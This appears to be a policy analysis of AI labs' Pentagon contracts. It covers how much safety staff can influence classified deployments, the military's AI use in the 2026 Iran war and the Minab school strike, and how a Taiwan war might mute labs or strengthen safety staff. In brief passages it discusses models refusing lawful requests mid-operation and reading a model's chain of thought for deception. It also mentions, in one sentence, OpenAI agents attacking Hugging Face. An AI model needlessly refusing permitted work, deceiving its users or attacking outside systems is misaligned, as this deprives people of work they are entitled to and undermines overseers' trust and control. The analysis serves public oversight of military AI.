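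Losing the contract would be a weak threat to a lab that earns very little from the military, and damages tied to a small contract might also be small. The signature on a statement to the government matters more because it makes a particular person responsible. Signing a false statement can be a crime, so a manager who can easily dismiss an internal warning may be much less willing to sign a statement that the evaluators have said is false.

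A determined company could still get around the requirement by having someone who reports to the product manager sign the certificate, or by negotiating for an easy test. The Navy's submarine program avoids the first problem by separating safety approval from responsibility for the schedule. The certificate in this example also covers only accuracy, so an evaluator could not refuse to sign out of fear that officials would use an accurate model to monitor Americans. Turner's review body, by contrast, could have objected to the contract itself.

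Internal review sometimes stops a military project. Turner says Google dropped a bid for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Reviewers can recognize a drone contract as weapons work from the bid, but they can't tell from an agreement for "any lawful government purpose" what the military will do with the model.

### What safety staff can do on classified systems

OpenAI's February 2026 agreement is the best available test of the leverage claim. OpenAI said it had earlier held back from classified work because its safeguards weren't ready. If that's true, a safety judgment delayed a military sale, as the leverage claim predicts. But OpenAI didn't say who made the judgment, what test the safeguards had failed, or whether the Pentagon had asked for one. It also reached the agreement on the day Trump banned Anthropic, so other considerations affected the timing.

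The published terms don't say that OpenAI's safety staff will run or certify the tests that autonomous systems must undergo. The company has discretion over its safeguards, and its managers can decide how much of that discretion to give to evaluators.

OpenAI also promised to keep safety and alignment researchers with security clearances "in the loop". In discussions of weapons, this phrase usually means a person must approve an action before it happens. OpenAI used it more loosely, saying the researchers would "help improve systems over time", which sounds like advice and maintenance. It didn't say how many researchers would be involved.

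Safety researchers with the right clearance could in principle study what OpenAI's classifiers flag, but the company has not said whether its staff can read the military's prompts or only see summaries. Even a flagged prompt may reveal little about the operation behind it. A request to compare two lists of names, for example, could be part of a payroll check or a surveillance program.

Departing researchers say Google has limited visibility into how the military uses Gemini on classified networks, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Turner suspects that Google installs the model on an air-gapped military network. If he is right, Google also loses one way to detect whether the model is misleading its users. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and trained staff can read this "chain of thought" for signs of deception.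 On an isolated network, the military would have to do this itself, and Turner doubts it has people trained for the job.

OpenAI controls its filters, but it has not said that a cleared researcher may block a request or suspend the model without a manager's approval. Google has given up any veto over lawful operations, so its researchers almost certainly don't have one either.

A researcher who sees something wrong can tell a manager. Google says it has dedicated channels for concerns and strict rules against retaliation. OpenAI said the Pentagon planned a working group of leaders from the labs, cloud providers and the department to discuss new AI capabilities and privacy, but OpenAI did not describe a way for researchers to bring complaints to the group. Federal law protects many contractor employees who report wrongdoing to an inspector general or Congress. But classified evidence can go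 only to people cleared to see it, so public appeals like those that worked in 2018 could now be a crime if they revealed such evidence.

### Clearances, refusals and who is left

The Pentagon can decide who holds a clearance and who needs to see a particular system. US clearances normally go only to American citizens, which probably excludes much of DeepMind's London staff. A lab with several hundred safety researchers might have only a handful who can examine the most dangerous uses of its models. Those few would struggle to get a second opinion from colleagues, and they could lose access if the military considered them troublesome.

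Commanders may also want safety staff to do work they didn't expect, such as reducing how often a model refuses requests. A model that refuses a lawful request in the middle of an operation is defective to the person using it, and refusals may be the easiest failure for the Pentagon to count. If a contract set a maximum refusal rate, evaluators would gain money and influence by helping to reduce refusals. Some of that work would make the model safer, since needless refusals can get people killed. But the same team might then have to argue for keeping refusals that the customer had asked it to remove.

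When a system produces many recommendations quickly, people find it harder to check each one for errors, warned Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. A safety researcher could report that users were approving targets too fast, but a commander who bought the model for its speed might see the fast approvals as a success.

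Resignations weaken the safety staff who remain. When someone leaves over military work, the team loses a likely objector, and the company can hire a replacement who knew about the contracts before applying. After a few years, the team may have no one who thinks the military work needs to be justified.

The best argument for staying is that safety staff can influence decisions from inside the company. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner (2026) recounts that Hassabis has said he once wanted protections for DeepMind's technology that didn't depend on trust, but later preferred to build trust within Google and have a seat "at the table" when safety questions arose. He had reason to doubt he could get formal protections, because Google had rejected DeepMind's attempts to gain more independence.

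Some evidence supports his view. Almost all of the 4,000 people who signed the Maven petition were still Google employees when the company gave up the contract. Dean's signature on the court brief drew attention because he was Google's chief scientist, and it would have worried the Pentagon less if he had already left. OpenAI added its clause on purchased data in March 2026 after criticism, including a letter from its own employees, although it didn't credit them for the change.

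Google's classified agreement is stronger evidence against the idea that senior staff can restrain a company from within. Hassabis and Dean both held senior positions and had signed the 2018 pledge, but the company accepted terms that Turner thought were close to the worst he could imagine. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Outsiders can't check whether he did, which is a weakness of private influence. An executive who achieved nothing can make the same claim as one who won an important concession.

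A safety researcher who can only advise loses little formal influence by resigning, and may be able to speak more freely afterward. A researcher whose signature the Pentagon requires has much more reason to stay, because the company would give the authority to sign to someone else.

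## How would war change the balance, from Iran in 2026 to a war over Taiwan?

The war with Iran increased the Pentagon's use of AI but left the frontier labs' commercial business intact, and there is little sign that it changed what they said about safety regulation. A war over Taiwan could cut off the chips the labs need and let the government decide who gets the remaining supply. Refusing the military's terms could then harm a lab far more than in 2026, even if the military provided less than a tenth of its revenue.

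### How the military used AI models in Iran

The air campaign against Iran began on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, still used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. This may not have defied Trump's order, because Hegseth had given the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude.

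OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon only hours before the bombing started. That agreement almost certainly did not bring OpenAI's models into the opening strikes, because the Pentagon took months to move work from Claude to other models. But xAI's Grok was involved in the war as well as Claude, since both ran inside Maven, the military's targeting system.

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes this as ten times what was possible before Maven. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but many teams worked at once and had chosen some targets long before. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) gives a reported total of 13,000 by April 6. That averages about 340 a day.

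Accounts differ on how much of this work the language models did. The Next Web reports that Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them and match them with weapons. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarizing documents whose contents then go into Maven. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, cites reports that the Pentagon also used AI to evaluate whether strikes were legal. Maven combines satellite images, radar and many other sources on one screen, so its speed is a poor measure of what Claude contributed.

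### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by then.

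The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 new walls and entrances separated it from the base. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site was therefore listed in Maven as a military facility and recommended as a target for the first day.

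Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. They expected the system to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and it is unclear why they thought it would. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true if the software worked as designed but staff misunderstood what it did.

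In March, Albergotti had reported a different explanation from sources who included former military officials. They blamed the people who build target lists and said AI was unlikely to have made this mistake. A simple internet search could have revealed the school. Software that compares old and new satellite images might also have caught the changes, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for that check.

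In both accounts, people supplied outdated intelligence, but the accounts differ on whether AI made other people less careful. Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight on that question because they took part in the investigation, but they are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not released its report.

None of this shows that Claude helped select the school. Maven's AI includes image recognition as well as language models. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that this attack did not necessarily involve the tools that use Claude. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role.

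The Pentagon had also weakened a safeguard unrelated to AI. Hegseth had cut about 90 percent of the staff on the teams that work to prevent civilian harm, leaving fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike, although such reviews had become routine. Bloomberg could not establish whether a review would have caught the error.

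In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He nevertheless said that the use would not have violated Anthropic's policies, since "a human made that final call, not Claude", as Amnesty International USA quotes him. The Next Web objected that he could not know whether the military had left the final decision to a person if he did not know how it had used Claude. This criticism is fair because, although Amodei could have inferred from public accounts that people approve strikes, Anthropic had no records of its own to confirm it.

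His answer also shows how little Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons covers, since the limit allows a system that helps people approve targets faster than they can check them. According to The Next Web, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, warned that human decisions could become little more than a "rubber stamp". An Anthropic evaluator who shared this worry could not have cited either of the company's two limits to stop the use.

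The Minab strike is some evidence that a deadly failure can lead to improvements in a military product. Afterward, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. The Pentagon could have tested for this weakness before the war by adding outdated records to Maven and counting how many it flagged. Anthropic's safety staff, however, could learn little from the failure without knowing whether Claude had been involved.

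### What the war changed

The war cannot explain why Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed. Anthropic's refusal, Trump's ban and OpenAI's agreement all came before the fighting.

Preparations for the war might explain the February deadline. The administration demanded an overwhelming air assault in the last days of that month, and officials may have wanted to settle the terms first. But officials worried mainly about the coming battle would have had good reason to postpone a quarrel with the maker of software they were about to use. The six-month transition let them punish Anthropic without giving up Claude immediately.

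The war had clearer effects once it started. Centcom's use of Claude made the model harder to remove, and in April the fighting gave the D.C. Circuit a reason to leave Anthropic's designation in force. The war also made it politically dangerous for Anthropic to withdraw support.

The labs kept speaking publicly about safety regulation. In June, Anthropic defended the states' power to regulate AI, and in September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. OpenAI's call followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so the war probably had little to do with it. No lab is known to have dropped its support for a safety bill because of the war.

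Their response to Minab was narrower. Amodei defended the principle of human approval, and no frontier lab is known to have changed its military terms because of the strike. OpenAI did say in July that it supported legislation on the highest-risk military uses, but it had been under pressure over its Pentagon contract since February. That pressure came from both the dispute with Anthropic and the war.

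The war led members of Congress to demand disclosure. In March, more than 120 Democrats wrote to Hegseth asking how much the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran. The Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee later voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released the Minab investigation. The House committee's defense bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of finishing it.

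Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report on the Iran school strike until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said its investigation was still under way, but officials had told Bloomberg it had been almost complete for months.

These provisions respond directly to the war, while the Senate committee's proposed rules for autonomous weapons have more to do with the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Those rules would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and shut it down. It is not clear that this would have saved the school in Minab, since people reviewed and launched that strike. A rule aimed at preventing a similar strike would require staff to check how old the intelligence is and give them enough time to do it.

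The war with Iran was a weak test of whether war makes AI companies less outspoken. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled in the spring while the United States was fighting, and AI companies could still buy chips.

### How a war over Taiwan would differ

Most of the world's capacity to make advanced chips is in Taiwan, mainly at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Anthropic warned investors that a military conflict or blockade there could severely disrupt global supply, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business*. Anthropic also said that factories elsewhere, including in the United States, might not produce enough to reduce this risk much in the foreseeable future.

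Switching suppliers would not solve the problem. Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google all design chips that TSMC makes, according to *AI巨頭Anthropic上市文件點名台灣！警告台積電供應風險 自爆曾受影響*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網. TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in Arizona, but most of its operations and supply chain remain in Taiwan. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A war that spread to shipping around South Korea could therefore cause a shortage of memory as well.

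The same report cites a 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimate that a war over Taiwan could cost the world economy up to $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of its annual output. The estimate covers total damage and is little guide to how any one company would fare. But businesses facing a loss on that scale would probably cut their spending on software, including AI.

The chips already in data centers would keep working during a blockade, so a lab could at first serve about as many customers as before, provided its data centers still had power and network connections. The shortage would hurt most when the lab needed more chips to train a new model, replace broken equipment or serve more users. Anthropic says that building and approving replacement factories takes so long that the disruption could last for years.

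A chip shortage could even help a lab that already had plenty of computing power, because the lab could raise its prices. A lab's commercial revenue might therefore hold up unless its customers went bankrupt or the government took over much of its capacity.

The government would have several ways to take that capacity. The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in February, lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders. It is much less clear whether the law could force a company to retrain a model or remove its safeguards.

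Anthropic would be especially exposed because it rents most of its computing power. The government could order a cloud provider to prioritize military work, and Anthropic would lose capacity without receiving an order itself. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. Its payments to SpaceX should reach about $37 billion a year. If Anthropic's revenue fell by half from its third-quarter pace, to $34 billion a year, the SpaceX payments alone would exceed it. Anthropic could cancel the SpaceX agreement, but it would also lose the computing power.

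Seizing a lab is a more extreme possibility. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that two special shares effectively control Anthropic but carry no claim on its profits. In an emergency such as a new war, the government might try to seize only those two shares and pay far less than the company's full value.

Porcaro thinks this is unlikely soon, and the obstacles are serious. Shareholders would sue, and engineers might leave. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it. A lab could still consider the possibility when deciding whether to oppose the government in public.

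A long war would also strain the Pentagon. Even the operations of 2026 exposed low munitions stocks and the limits of American defense factories, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The Pentagon would want AI to help plan repairs, move supplies and choose where to use scarce missiles, but the labs would have to compete for money with missile makers and shipbuilders.

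All this assumes the United States joins the war. If China blockaded Taiwan and American forces stayed out, the labs could lose their chip supply without gaining much military business. They would then depend on Washington mainly for access to the remaining chips.

### Two illustrations of military revenue

Suppose a lab earns $60 billion a year from commercial customers and $0.5 billion from the military, so the military provides 0.8 percent of its revenue. In Illustration A, a Taiwan war halves the lab's commercial revenue while its military revenue rises to $10 billion. In Illustration B, commercial revenue stays the same and military revenue rises to $5 billion. These figures are invented and are not forecasts of any company's sales.

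The cost of refusing military terms is the lost military revenue, plus lost sales through partners and customers, plus the expected cost of other government action. The table assumes refusing would cost the lab all its military revenue and 3 percent of its commercial revenue. It also assumes that in peacetime, refusing makes the government 5 percentage points more likely to take an action that costs the lab a tenth of its commercial revenue. In wartime, the increase is 20 points and the action costs half of commercial revenue, because the government could deny the lab computing power.

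| Billions of dollars a year | Peacetime | Illustration A: commercial revenue halves | Illustration B: commercial revenue holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial revenue | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Military revenue | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Military share of revenue | 0.8% | 25% | 7.7% |
| Lost direct revenue | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Lost sales through partners and customers | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Expected cost of other government action | 0.3 | 3 | 6 |
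| Total cost of refusing | 2.6 | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| Total as a share of revenue | 4% | 35% | 20% |

Refusing costs almost the same in the two wartime cases, although the military's share of revenue is more than three times as high in Illustration A. In Illustration B, nearly half the cost comes from the risk of government action against the lab's commercial business. If that risk stayed at its peacetime level, the total cost would fall to about $11 billion in A and $7 billion in B.

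Managers would still face more pressure in Illustration A, because they would be risking about a third of the lab's remaining revenue after it had already lost half its commercial sales. A lab with large fixed payments for computing might not survive both losses.

The cost of refusing also depends on whether the lab could resell the computing capacity the military had used. If commercial customers were waiting for capacity in Illustration B, the lab might resell all of it at the same price, which would reduce the cost of refusing from $12.8 billion to $7.8 billion. In Illustration A, the lab would find few buyers if commercial revenue had halved because customers had no money.

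On money alone, the lab should refuse only if accepting would cost more than the totals in the table. Accepting might cost less during a long war, since staff would have fewer other jobs to go to and customers might approve of the work. But the legal risk would grow, because a model the military used in thousands of strikes would be much more likely to contribute to an unlawful killing than one used in an office pilot project.

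One lab could earn $10 billion in military revenue, but that would be a big change. It is slightly less than 1 percent of the roughly $1.07 trillion in the Senate committee's 2027 defense bill, and almost a quarter of the $43 billion the administration requested to start multiyear contracts for critical munitions. If the Pentagon were running out of missiles, it might prefer to spend the money on them.

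### Forecast: when war would quiet the labs

Labs are most likely to mute their safety objections if the Pentagon can easily replace one lab's model with another's. It already has agreements with several suppliers, and each has seen what happened to Anthropic. In a Taiwan war, a lab that annoyed the government could lose both its contract and its place in line for computing power.

Broad emergency powers would add to the pressure. Courts usually defer to the government on military needs, and a lab that won its case after a year might already have lost its customers. Even without an explicit threat, lab managers could see the danger of criticizing officials who allocate chips.

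In a war over Taiwan, public pressure for unity would probably be stronger than it was over Iran. The labs have long justified their military work as part of a contest with China, and during a war with China, critics would accuse a lab that backed a law to slow AI development of helping the enemy. A lab could more easily support rules against the theft of models, since the government would want those too. Labs would therefore probably grow quieter about proposals to pause development or license models sooner than about proposals on security.

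The strongest objection is that a chip shortage would make the labs harder to replace. If every data center were full, the Pentagon could not easily move its work to another lab, because that lab might have no room for it. A lab with spare computing power would then have more freedom to speak than any lab had in 2026.

This objection is stronger for Google, which owns many of its data centers, than for Anthropic. The government could leave the chips Anthropic rents where they were and have the cloud provider run another company's model on them. The military would still have to rewrite prompts and retest its software, which took months when it replaced Claude, but a war lasting years would leave enough time for that.

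A long war that brought the United States into direct combat over Taiwan would probably make most labs quieter about laws that slow AI development or restrict its military use. This forecast deserves moderate confidence at best, because it rests on one limited war, the punishment of one company and a hypothetical chip shortage.

### Forecast: when war would strengthen safety staff

Safety staff would gain most if few labs could supply the military, model failures had serious consequences and the Pentagon tested what it bought. With few suppliers, the Pentagon could not easily drop a lab that asked for two more weeks of testing. But managers could use that bargaining power to demand higher prices instead, so safety staff would benefit only if the contract required evidence from them.

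Failures would probably harm the military more in a war over Taiwan. At Minab, the dead were Iranian civilians, and the immediate military loss was two missiles. If a model sent scarce missiles to the wrong place during a war with China, American forces might have none left for the next attack. Commanders would then have a direct interest in knowing how often the model made mistakes.

A longer war would also provide more evidence of how models fail. If a model repeatedly confused fishing boats with landing craft, the military could record the errors and require the lab to fix them before delivering a new version. Evaluators could use the records to design better tests. Both would depend on the Pentagon sharing enough of its records, and Anthropic's experience after Minab suggests it might not.

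The strongest objection is that the Pentagon would be least willing to wait for tests at the moments when they mattered most. Before the attack on Iran, the administration's demand for speed left less time to confirm targets, and Centcom had almost no civilian-harm staff to check them. A Chinese fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait would create even more urgency. Commanders might reasonably accept an unreliable model if the alternative was no warning.

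The objection is strongest in the first weeks. Later in a long war, the Pentagon could test a new model while troops kept using the old one, especially if a chip shortage had slowed new releases. Palantir's change to Maven also shows that a supplier can add a useful check within months. In a longer war, safety staff are therefore more likely to gain influence after the opening battles than during them.

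Muting is more likely than leverage because the government already has the power to punish a lab but has not built the testing system that leverage requires. The Pentagon could make leverage more likely by expanding its independent testing office before a war, and by agreeing with the labs on which failure records their cleared staff may see.
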